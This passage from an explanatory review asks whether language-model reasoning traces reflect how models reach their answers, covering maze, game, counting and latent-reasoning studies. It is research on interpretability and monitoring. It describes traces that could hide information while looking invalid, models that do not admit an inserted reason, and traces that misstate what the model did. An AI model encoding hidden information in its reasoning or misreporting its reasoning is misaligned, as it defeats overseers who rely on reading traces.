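| C–D | Goal | Goal | No |
| C–G | Goal | Start | Yes |

The route consists of the passages whose two directions give different answers. A network can find these answers without following the walk move by move. It assigns one position to each direction of each passage, ten in all. An early layer uses the local layout to find the next move at every position. In the next layer, each position looks up the move it points to and copies where that move points, so it now points two moves ahead. A second round of copying extends this to four moves and a third to eight, which covers the longest walk in this maze.

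A loop-free maze on a 30 by 30 grid has at most 900 free cells and 899 passages, so the walk has at most 1,798 moves. Eleven rounds of doubling cover 2,048 moves. A transformer with a couple of dozen layers could perform these rounds, and a trace thousands of tokens long would provide plenty of positions for the computation.

No experiment has shown that the maze models do anything like this. The method requires a maze without loops, which would fit the swapped Wilson model's failure on open mazes. But the swapped Searchformer-style model solved most open mazes, so it must have used another method.

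Doubling also works for some arithmetic. "Add 3, then add 5" becomes "add 8" whatever the starting number is. But the word problems also multiply one calculated quantity by another, such as manatees per marsh by organs per manatee, and complexity theorists know of no general way to compress long calculations of that kind into a few parallel rounds. This supports Puduppully and colleagues' suggestion that longer chains explain why the word problems gave different results from the mazes. It doesn't prove it, because even 23 operations is a small, fixed number, so there may be a shortcut that the models failed to learn.

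*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between breadth-first search, which can examine many independent states at once, and backtracking from deep in a search, which requires the network to keep track of nested unfinished branches. The paper's lower bound on error assumes that the number of layers limits how deep a search tree one pass can handle. Tests on 54 small Countdown models partly support this assumption. Doubling the width at a fixed number of layers changed the best accuracy on depth-first searches by less than one point. Deep models beat wide ones by up to 11.25 points when the network identified tokens by absolute position, but by less than one point when it used a better scheme based on relative distances.

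### Traces that only look irrelevant

All this assumes that the trace is independent of the problem. Training on swapped traces pushes a model towards independence, but a reader can't confirm it by inspecting the trace. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally plausible ways to begin the search of an imaginary maze. Its choice among them could carry ten bits of information, enough to identify any cell in the real maze, and the trace would still fail every validity check.

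*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph et al., 2025) gives a simple example of such a code. A program can calculate each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...) from the ones before it. Another program could add ten to each number before writing it (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, ...) and subtract ten before using it. Every number this program writes is wrong, but it uses all of them to calculate later ones.

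If a model does use its tokens as a code, it can compute in serial steps, which filler tokens don't allow. Replacing its trace with another should then make its plans fail.

### Prompt augmentation and State over Tokens

Kambhampati and colleagues describe intermediate tokens as prompt augmentation. A model adds tokens to its own prompt, and they help if

P(correct answer | problem + added tokens) > P(correct answer | problem)

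The added tokens don't have to make sense to a person or describe any steps. This explanation fits correct traces, swapped traces and dots, but only by restating that the tokens help. It doesn't predict which tokens will help or what will happen if someone edits them.

The inequality also compares the same model with and without the tokens. The maze swap doesn't test it directly, because the solution-only model and the swapped model have different parameters. Dualformer's two modes are closer to a direct test, since the same network found optimal plans more often when it wrote a trace first. The filler results for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are direct tests, and they satisfy the inequality even when the filler tokens are dots.

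Levy and colleagues treat the tokens as the stored state of a computation. They compare the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds, and can add only one word each time. In their notation,

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Between passes, everything the model knows about its earlier work has to be recoverable from the text. The paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't test the idea, but it leads to firmer predictions. Changing tokens that hold state should change what follows, even if those tokens look meaningless, while a paraphrase that preserves the ordinary meaning could destroy the state.

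Filler is an awkward case for this account because a row of identical dots holds no intermediate results, yet Brauer and colleagues showed that the hidden values at the dots affect the answer. They ran a model on two questions that used the same given number but different facts, and copied the hidden values at the dots from the first run into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the second run's most likely next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. Levy and colleagues are still right that nothing else persists, since the network could recompute those hidden values from the question and the dots, but the dots contribute only their number and position.

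The two accounts are therefore compatible, and differ mainly in the questions they leave open. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't replace the traces produced by the maze models trained on swapped traces. Doing so would have helped show whether those tokens store results.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some researchers have removed the words but kept the serial steps. In Coconut, a training method from 2024, the model feeds its final-layer vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. Each step adds a full pass that depends on the last, so opaque serial depth is multiplied by the number of steps. A vector can also hold far more information than a token, and the Coconut paper suggested that it could represent several branches of a search at once.

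Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found evidence against that interpretation. They trained Coconut models and similar models called CODI to use six vector steps. On ProsQA, a logic test that requires following a chain of categories past false branches, a small Coconut model scored 98.0 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for a model trained to answer immediately. But when they stopped the vector steps early, or skipped them entirely, the Coconut and CODI models almost always gave the same answers.

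They then trained single models that could answer immediately, reason in words first, or reason with vectors first. In these models, vectors no longer beat immediate answers on the logic tests, so their earlier advantage probably came from training on worked solutions rather than from computation at test time. Dualformer's strong plan-only results also suggest this.

Arithmetic problems did require the vector steps. In one problem, the model had to find the total time needed to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted a Coconut model's vectors into their nearest words and numbers, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order. For correctly answered problems, they could recover a complete expected solution in at most 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. They could do so far less often for wrong answers. Writing the steps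 in words was still 3.5 to 29.3 points more accurate than using vectors.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, report behaviour that looks more like search. They studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden values through the same four layers repeatedly. Because it was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, they could read off its preferred answer after each one. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and 30 repetitions per answer.

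The model first spread its probability over all four options and then began to favour one. In 32 percent of cases, it held one leading answer for at least three repetitions and later settled on another. For example, when asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In these switches, the earlier answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice among the three wrong options. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out.

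Cui and Ye call this search and backtracking, but the evidence is weaker than those words suggest. The model was choosing among four options in the prompt, not generating new states and returning to old ones as A* does. A network that gradually improves a single estimate could also change its leading answer. Only 52 percent of the switches ended on the correct option. Accuracy was higher on questions where the model switched, but that doesn't show that switching caused the improvement. The results show that a model can revise a provisional answer without writing anything, so the absence of "wait" or "let me reconsider" from a trace isn't evidence that the model didn't revise its answer.

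## Whether large reasoning models search when they plan

Large reasoning models often write pages of "if I go here, then..." before they give a plan. This exploration may or may not influence the plan, and a language model can also revise its answer without writing anything.

### How far ahead reasoning models are

The most direct comparison is in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, February 2026), which tested several models on 300 four-block problems in Blocksworld, a block-stacking task. It also tested them on a "Mystery" version, which has the same rules but uses unrelated words for the actions and relations. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block that sits on another block "craves" it.

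| Model | Reasoning model? | Ordinary names (%) | Mystery names (%) | Average tokens, Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 38 | 0 | 1,479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | No | 40 | 2 | 1,142 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 92 | 18 | 3,837 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 81 | 8 | 8,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | 66 | 10 | 10,636 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 96 | 35 | 16,186 |

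QwQ-32B is a reasoning model of the same size and family as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and it does far better on both versions. But GPT-4.1, an ordinary model that wrote out its steps, beat both of the smaller reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) tested ordinary models, which don't produce long reasoning traces, on 50 planning tasks described in plain language, and checked every plan with a program. The best result came from GPT-4o, which solved 77.5 percent of the 40 solvable tasks when told to think step by step, compared with 57.5 percent when it gave its plan directly. When models had to act one step at a time, and a single illegal action ended the attempt, the best score was 40.0 percent. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, so these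 figures are a baseline and don't measure the difference between ordinary and reasoning models.

They also tried adding a search from outside with Tree of Thoughts, a method in which software asks the model for three ways to continue each partial plan, has the model score them, keeps the two best partial plans and repeats this up to six times. This used about 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly and lowered the success rate of three of the four models. With only 40 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that following a search procedure is enough to produce better plans.

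Reasoning models still fail on some simple problems. In *SokoBench*, published in January 2026, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on Sokoban levels with a single corridor and one box. The player only has to keep pushing the box in one direction, but accuracy fell once the solution took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues blame miscounting, because a small chance of losing count at each cell adds up over a long corridor.

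There is almost nothing to search in a corridor, so we can learn little about search from these failures. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the level in a formal language, and a conventional planning program then found the moves. The model still failed on many long corridors, mostly because its description didn't match the level. A model can therefore score low on a planning test because of a weakness unrelated to planning.

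All these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### Three claims about search

The claim that a reasoning model searches can mean that its trace looks like search, because it lists options, explores some of them and returns to earlier ones. It can also mean that the trace affects the answer, so that different text would have led to a different plan. Or it can mean that the model chose its answer because of what the search in the trace found.

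A trace can affect the answer even if the answer does not result from the search. For example, a model might favour the move that its trace mentions most often. Its choice would then depend on the text of the trace, but not on whether the search showed that move to be good.

All three claims are hard to test on the leading companies' models, because the companies usually publish only summaries of the traces. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament among 27 models but could analyse only 14, because the other 13, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't provide full traces. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

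### Search trees from a board game

The tournament, published in May 2026, used four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Chen and colleagues chose it because it is much rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves. Every pair of models played four games, and the 14 models with full traces produced 9,696 traces.

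GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree, which could include only moves explicitly considered in the trace. The first level holds the moves the model considered playing, the second holds the opponent's replies to those moves, and so on. For example, if the model considers two moves, (2,4) and (0,3), and discusses two possible replies to (2,4), the tree has two branches, and only the (2,4) branch goes deeper.

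To check the method, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical in 75 percent of cases and typically differed by one move in the rest. GPT-5 was somewhat less accurate on deeper moves, but it didn't systematically leave them out.

Models with larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two settings of reasoning effort, and it had larger trees and won more at the higher one. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that search improves play. It is causal evidence that greater reasoning effort improves play, but the higher setting produces more text of every kind, including board description and checking, so the extra search may not be what helped.

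The trees were shallow, with a model's deepest line in a trace averaging 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. A 2023 study by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people search four to six moves deep in the same game. But that study inferred depth from the moves people played, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only the moves the models wrote down. A person who had to write out every line might also record fewer moves than they considered.

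The hand-drawn trees contain 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies by the opponent, or fewer than one reply for every four candidates. Most of what the models wrote is therefore closer to a list of options than to a tree.

The number of first moves a model considered predicted how often it won. Once the analysis controlled for this number, search depth didn't improve the prediction. But the analysis covered only 14 models, and those that considered more first moves also tended to search deeper, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from depth.

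### Longer traces and checking

A longer trace doesn't necessarily contain more exploration. In a study of 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, June 2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8 percent at the easiest level to 5.7 percent at the hardest, while its average output grew from about 4,200 to 19,900 tokens.

For open models, the researchers converted reasoning traces into graphs. Each node is a claim about the puzzle, such as "there is a tent in this cell", and arrows connect it to the claims that follow from it. A program tests the claims against the actual puzzle. Some claims lead to the solution, while others come afterwards and check it. Longer traces tended to have a higher ratio of checking claims to solving claims (a correlation of 0.53).

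They also measured how focused a trace is. Their method gives equal weight to each starting claim and passes the weight along the arrows. The efficiency score is

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

where V is the number of claims in the trace, C is the smallest number needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the weights, which rises as the weight spreads over more claims. Suppose a trace has 100 claims and the solution needs 20. If the weight spreads evenly over all 100, η is 0. If it spreads evenly over just 20 of them, η is 1.

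Efficiency had almost no correlation with length (−0.05), and the same model could solve the same puzzle once with a focused trace and once with a diffuse one. The graphs are imperfect because language models extracted the claims and the links between them. When the researchers checked 200 inferences by hand, 75.5 percent were completely correct. The graphs also describe only how the written claims fit together, so a well-organised trace could still have no influence on the answer.

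### Do the trees predict the moves?

Chen and colleagues next asked whether the models' moves followed from their trees. They compared four possible rules for choosing a move from a tree. All four use a score h(s) for a board position s, which adds points for the player's pieces near the centre and partly completed lines, and subtracts points for the opponent's.

The full-tree rule is the standard way to search a two-player game. It scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards:

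- V(s) = h(s) if the tree stops at s
- V(s) = the highest V among the next positions if the model is to move
- V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions if the opponent is to move

The myopic rule ignores everything after the model's own next move, so V(s) = h(s) for each candidate. The discount rule mixes the two. When the opponent is to move, for example,

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (the lowest V among the next positions)

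If γ is 0, this is the myopic rule, and if γ is 1, it is the full-tree rule. The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move by h alone.

Here is a small invented example. A trace considers moves A and B. The position scores 2 after A and 1 after B, so A looks better at first. The trace then considers two replies to A, which lead to scores of −3 and 1, and two replies to B, which lead to 0 and 2. A third legal move, C, would score 3, but the trace never mentions it. Chen and colleagues assume that a player chooses each available move with a probability proportional to e^V, which gives:

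| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | −3 | 0 | 5% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| No tree | 2 | 1 | 24%, because C is also available |

If a model often plays moves like A after writing down the reply that refutes them, the myopic rule will predict its choices better than the full-tree rule.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule did so 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting value of γ was close to zero for every model. Predictions that used the trace's list of candidates were also better than those of the no-tree rule, so the trees do contain information about the choice. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found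 that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated players that used each rule, and it identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 sets of trees. When they repeated the analysis with a more general way of scoring positions, the myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models, but γ was no longer close to zero for three of them. It was 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, so deeper moves may have had some influence on these models.

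"Myopic" also overstates how short-sighted the rule is. The opponent moves next, and the score counts the opponent's partly completed lines, so a position where the opponent has three in a row can score badly even with no replies in the tree. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. They may have been anticipating replies by recognising dangerous patterns, without checking each reply.

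Another difficulty is that most candidate moves in the trees have no listed reply. The full-tree rule scores these just after the model has moved, but it scores the others after the opponent has replied, which usually makes the position look worse. If models examine their favourite move most closely, the rule will lower the score of the move they are about to play. A model could use its lookahead sensibly, for instance by rejecting a move only when it finds a losing reply, and still fit the full-tree rule badly. Repeating the analysis on turns where every candidate has at least one reply would help to settle this.

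### Deleting parts of the trace

Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models to test whether the traces caused the models' choices, since accurate prediction alone doesn't establish causation. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role and by the moves it discussed. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the original model as its finished reasoning, and made it choose a move immediately.

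They always deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision, since the model could otherwise just repeat it. Deleting only these paragraphs changed the move on at most 2.1 percent of turns. They then also deleted either the branch about the chosen move or, for comparison, the largest branch about a rejected move. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of turns on which the move changed for each of the three models, in order.

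| What the researchers did to the branch | Chosen move's branch | Rejected move's branch |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted all of it | 32.0 / 38.8 / 60.2 | 1.2 / 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Put back paragraphs about the first move only | 4.1 / 2.5 / 4.5 | 2.1 / 0.0 / 1.7 |
| Put back paragraphs about replies as well | 3.7 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 1.7 / 0.0 / 1.7 |

Deleting the chosen branch often changed the move, while deleting a rejected branch hardly ever did. This is strong evidence that the trace affects the answer. But even with the entire chosen branch deleted, the models chose the same move on 40 to 68 percent of turns, presumably because of the board itself or other parts of the trace.

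Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect, because restoring the first-move paragraphs was nearly enough to restore the original choice. But those paragraphs can include verdicts on a move that came from deeper lookahead. Suppose a model writes out an opponent's reply and its own answer to it, and then writes "so (2,4) looks strong". That sentence mentions only the first move, so the researchers would put it back. The model would then choose (2,4) again without the deeper analysis, even if that analysis was the reason it wrote the verdict.

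The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis when it picks a move, but it doesn't show whether that analysis shaped the verdict. It also provides little evidence about long lines of play because, according to the paper's description of the method, the last step restored only paragraphs that dealt exclusively with the opponent's replies.

### Which sentences change the answer

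An experiment can capture indirect effects only if the model rewrites everything that follows the edit. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics problems in *Thought Anchors*. They used 20 traces by DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

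For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. In the second case, the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They kept only the continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning, and calculated

importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are the same. Suppose the model answers "19" 80 percent of the time and "20" 20 percent of the time when the sentence is present, but "19" 40 percent of the time and "20" 60 percent of the time when it isn't. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

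One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model is at first on course to answer 20. But the leading 6 is written as 110 in binary, without the initial zero, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal first, and from there its chance of reaching 19 rises sharply. Stopping the model there and forcing an answer wouldn't reveal this rise, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation.

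Across the 20 traces, sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer, and sentences that carry out a calculation had less. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. These results are compatible because a model that has decided to convert a number to decimal will probably do the calculation however the next sentence is worded. The decision therefore matters more, even though the answer appears only after the calculation.

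They also blocked the network from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed with those from resampling for 19 of the 20 traces, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20.

This is good evidence that what a model writes affects its answer, including by changing the text it writes afterwards. Of the evidence here, it also comes closest to showing that changes of direction matter, as they would in a search. But it covers one model and ten mathematics problems, chosen because the model sometimes failed on them, and no planning tasks. The same method would work on four-in-a-row. Researchers could remove a reply that refutes a move, let the model continue its trace from there, and see whether it now plays that move.

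### Answers that the trace doesn't contain

If the answer results from the written steps, those steps should be visible in the trace. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, looked for them in a much simpler task, counting identical items such as a long row of the letter a. The typical model of the 205 they tested stopped giving exact counts reliably at about 50 items. In the 77 models they could compare with reasoning on and off, the median change in performance was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens.

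They then examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them, or 62 percent, the visible reasoning didn't lead to the number the model gave. Some traces described a careful method without carrying it out, and others named a number before any counting and then "confirmed" it. Of 80 correct counts on sequences longer than the model could normally manage, 30 came without any counting. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was the correct number.

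These figures partly reflect how companies present traces, since some show only a summary and the missing steps could be in the hidden text. The 434 also include traces that hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Still, the figures show that a model can describe a procedure it didn't visibly carry out.

Written reasoning is also unusually ill-suited to counting identical items. If a model writes "that makes 40", nothing in the row shows which item was the fortieth. The Sokoban corridors probably cause similar trouble because the model receives them as long rows of repeated characters. Traces are more useful when the items differ. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that models counting distinguishable items use their traces to retrieve the items one by one, and that their internal representations of the count are then more distinct.

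Dai and Fan found the same contrast in a task closer to planning, in which a model follows four objects through a series of swaps. Reasoning let 12 of 13 models handle longer series, with a median improvement of 4.6 times.

In one model, the researchers also replaced the hidden values at the last swap with those from a different series. When the model answered immediately, its answers shifted towards that other series. When it could reason first, it went back over the written swaps and undid the effect of the replacement in 38 of 39 cases, so here the answer very probably did come from the steps in the trace.

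### What changes inside QwQ-32B

A trace can also help a model in ways other than search. To study QwQ-32B's long traces, Kharlapenko and colleagues looked inside the network as it solved Mystery Blocksworld problems. They used 15 sets of replacement names, and accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent depending on the words. Accuracy was among the lowest for names with a strong meaning of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest", apparently because the model had trouble ignoring that meaning. With random strings of letters, the model recognised the problem as Blocksworld and wrote much shorter traces, so the researchers left that set out of the analysis.

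Every 200 tokens, they recorded the network's hidden values at the words for each action and averaged them over many traces. They then subtracted the average across all actions, leaving a vector for what distinguishes each one. If the network keeps treating "attack" as violence, the vector for "attack" should have little in common with the vectors for "pick up" under other names. The vectors should become similar if the network learns what the action does in the puzzle.

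Vectors for the same action under different names grew more similar until about 7,000 tokens into the trace, while vectors for different actions moved apart. The convergence levelled off around the point where the model typically switched from examining single actions to building sequences of them.

To test whether this helps, the researchers took vectors from late in successful traces and added them early in traces for other problems, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At each word for an action or relation, they replaced the hidden values h with

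h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

where v is the late vector, and then rescaled the result to its original length. Accuracy rose, by up to about 10 points for some sets of names. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names worked best, which suggests that the useful part is the action's role in the puzzle.

The average gain was small. Even random vectors raised accuracy in the early layers, perhaps by disrupting the misleading everyday meaning of the words, so part of the gain had another cause. The late vectors clearly outperformed random ones only from about layer 20. Subtracting an action's own vector lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting a mismatched one. But the model kept reasonable accuracy when the researchers gave every action the same vector, so these representations can be only part of the explanation.

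A trace could help without being a search that a reader can follow. Each time the model writes about attacking a block and works out what happens, it adds another example of what "attack" means in this puzzle. Later passes through the network can draw on these examples. Even exploration that leads nowhere and has no bearing on the final plan could help in this way.

Kharlapenko and colleagues then had QwQ's base model, which has no reasoning training, read the same traces. Its representations converged similarly, but slightly more slowly. The ability to adapt to new meanings therefore doesn't come from reasoning training, which seems instead to add the habit of writing text long enough to use that ability. Convergence alone also isn't evidence of planning, since it occurs in a model that is only reading a solution it didn't write. The researchers couldn't test whether the vectors would help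 the base model plan, because it broke down on such long texts.

A version of the maze swap could test whether QwQ uses the early part of its trace to learn the vocabulary or to search for a plan. Researchers could give QwQ the first 7,000 tokens of a trace for a different puzzle that uses the same names, then ask it to solve the current puzzle with only a short trace of its own. If it did as well as it does with the first 7,000 tokens of its own trace for the current puzzle, it would mainly be using that part of the trace to learn what the words mean. If it did much worse, it would need the exploration of the current puzzle that those tokens contain.

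## The case against reading traces as thoughts, and the replies

QwQ-32B's long traces may help it partly by repeatedly exposing the network to unfamiliar words, even when the exploration in them is unproductive. Someone who read such a trace as a train of thought would misunderstand what it does. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this mistake is common and harmful, and urge researchers to stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking.

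### The argument and its scope

Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. In small models whose traces a program can check, correct answers can follow invalid traces, and training on traces from the wrong problem can preserve accuracy or even raise it.
2. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards correct answers and ignores the content of the trace.
3. Nobody can mechanically check a long trace in ordinary language, so readers judge it by how plausible it sounds.
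4. Seeing a trace makes people more likely to accept an answer, including a wrong one.
5. Therefore, people shouldn't treat traces as records of how a model reached its answer, or use them to decide whether to trust it.

The evidence for the claim about trust comes from a 2026 experiment by Palod, Biswas and colleagues, in which participants couldn't check the answers themselves. Seeing a trace or a summary of one raised their trust whether or not the answer was right. This finding is about readers and could hold even if every trace were an accurate record. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer rather than relying on the trace, which works for a maze or a proof but is harder when there is no test for a right answer.

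The argument covers only the unfiltered tokens a model writes before its answer. It excludes calls to outside tools, which must be in a form the tools can process, and the tidied summaries that companies show to users. Kambhampati and colleagues do not object to research on how the tokens help the model itself, and they give Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence experiments as an example.

They concede that intermediate tokens could have interpretable meaning, and claim only that the tokens "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning". They add that any meaning a reader finds may be a coincidence inherited from human writing in the training data.

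A single model that succeeds with meaningless traces is enough to prove that claim, and the maze models trained on swapped traces come close to proving it. But the paper also advises researchers to stop "assuming (or looking for)" meaning that a user could read. The concession supports only the advice to stop assuming, because if some traces have meaning and others don't, researchers have to look to find out which do.

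The argument also moves between two standards. Early on, Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the answer follows logically from the problem and the trace (validity). In their conclusion, they ask whether the model's internal computations match the text (faithfulness). The maze and word-problem checkers tested only validity.

### Invalid traces in small models

An invalid trace can still help a model. One word-problem model never wrote a valid trace but seemed to store intermediate results in a block of scrambled words. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, agree that an invalid trace doesn't show that "no useful reasoning occurred internally". The position paper also accepts that the tokens can help a model, as its prompt-augmentation account assumes, but argues that they can do so without informing a reader. That is a good answer for the scrambled block, which nobody could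 read, but a weaker one for a trace with one wrong input that happens to have the right value, because a reader would still learn most of the derivation.

Another reply is that models trained from scratch learn what their tokens mean only from the experiment, while a pretrained model has already been trained on many texts in which a sentence such as "I should avoid this" affects what comes next.

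Kambhampati and colleagues reply that fine-tuned language models can also give correct answers after wrong traces. However, in most of the question-answering tests they cite, even correct traces helped little. More recent experiments have directly changed or blocked parts of pretrained models' traces.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared in the answer. They then inserted a sentence into the model's trace telling it to leave that item out, for a reason that was either plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited Einstein's name, or extreme, such as hatred of humans. Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

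| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that include the item, before → after (%) | Replies that admit the inserted reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 99.7 → 43.6 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 99.7 → 26.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 99.8 → 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 99.8 → 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 99.6 → 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 99.6 → 7.8 | 1.0 |

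Kambhampati and colleagues grant that intermediate tokens change the probabilities of later ones, as any text in the prompt does. In this experiment, though, the change was the one we would expect from the sentence's ordinary English meaning. That is hard to explain if the model makes no use of the text's meaning. The experiment doesn't show that models depend as strongly on sentences they write themselves, or that a long plan follows from its trace in the same way.

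The low rates of admission are a separate problem. The inserted reason was visible in the trace, so someone who read the trace would have learned more than someone who asked the model. The rates also include replies about lists that still contained the item. If R1 admitted the plausible reason only when it had left the item out, it did so in about 63 percent of those cases, compared with 35.3 percent of all replies.

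Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied traces that models wrote themselves, on the simpler task of adding numbers of up to six digits. The models were three published versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training. Dalton gave each version the others' traces and asked for the final answer. All three did best with traces from the last version, the only one trained with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Which version read the traces made little difference. The useful content was therefore in the text, although versions of one model could share a code that outsiders wouldn't understand.

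Dalton also blocked the network from attending to particular statements. In the last version, blocking statements about carries, such as the 1 carried from 7 + 8, affected later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. A person would expect carries to matter when adding numbers. But the version from the previous stage was about as sensitive to them and didn't gain comparable accuracy from its traces, so relying on the right statements isn't enough to produce better answers.

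### How strict the check should be

The maze checker fails an entire trace for one illegal line. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose reporting two figures:

step validity rate = average over traces of (valid steps ÷ all steps)

verified solution rate = share of traces in which every step is valid

Suppose one trace has 200 valid steps and another has 199 valid steps and one mistake. The step validity rate is 99.75 percent, but the verified solution rate is only 50 percent. People can disagree about whether traces are "mostly valid" only because they have different figures in mind.

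The right figure depends on the purpose. One false step invalidates a proof, but a reader who wants to know which corridors a model considered can tolerate a few bad lines. A model can also inflate its step validity rate by adding trivial true statements. In a search trace, it is unclear how to score the lines after a mistake, since some are illegal only because of that mistake.

Strict checking may exaggerate how badly models trained on correct traces do, but it can't explain the results with swapped traces, which describe a different maze from the one being solved, starting with their first line.

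### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Most of the mismatch between valid traces and correct answers appeared on problems unlike those in training, so it isn't evidence that traces are unreliable everywhere. Puduppully and colleagues reply that nobody should assume traces remain reliable on harder or less familiar tasks, which are often where people most want to inspect them. They also call it "unwarranted" to extrapolate directly from their small models to the most advanced systems.

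Both points are sound. A large language model has trained on far more kinds of problem than a maze model, so fewer tasks should be unfamiliar to it. But outsiders can't see its training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unfamiliar. Only tests on the model itself can show how reliable its traces are.

### Rewards that ignore the trace

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by rewarding correct answers and the right output format, and its traces mixed English and Chinese. Kambhampati and colleagues expect that any readable meaning may fade with more training of this kind. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, also doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces, and called the chances "not very high" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

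The maze experiments showed that rewarding answers can still preserve valid traces in a model that seldom succeeds without them. The effect on a reasoning model should therefore depend on whether it can reach the answer without the written steps.

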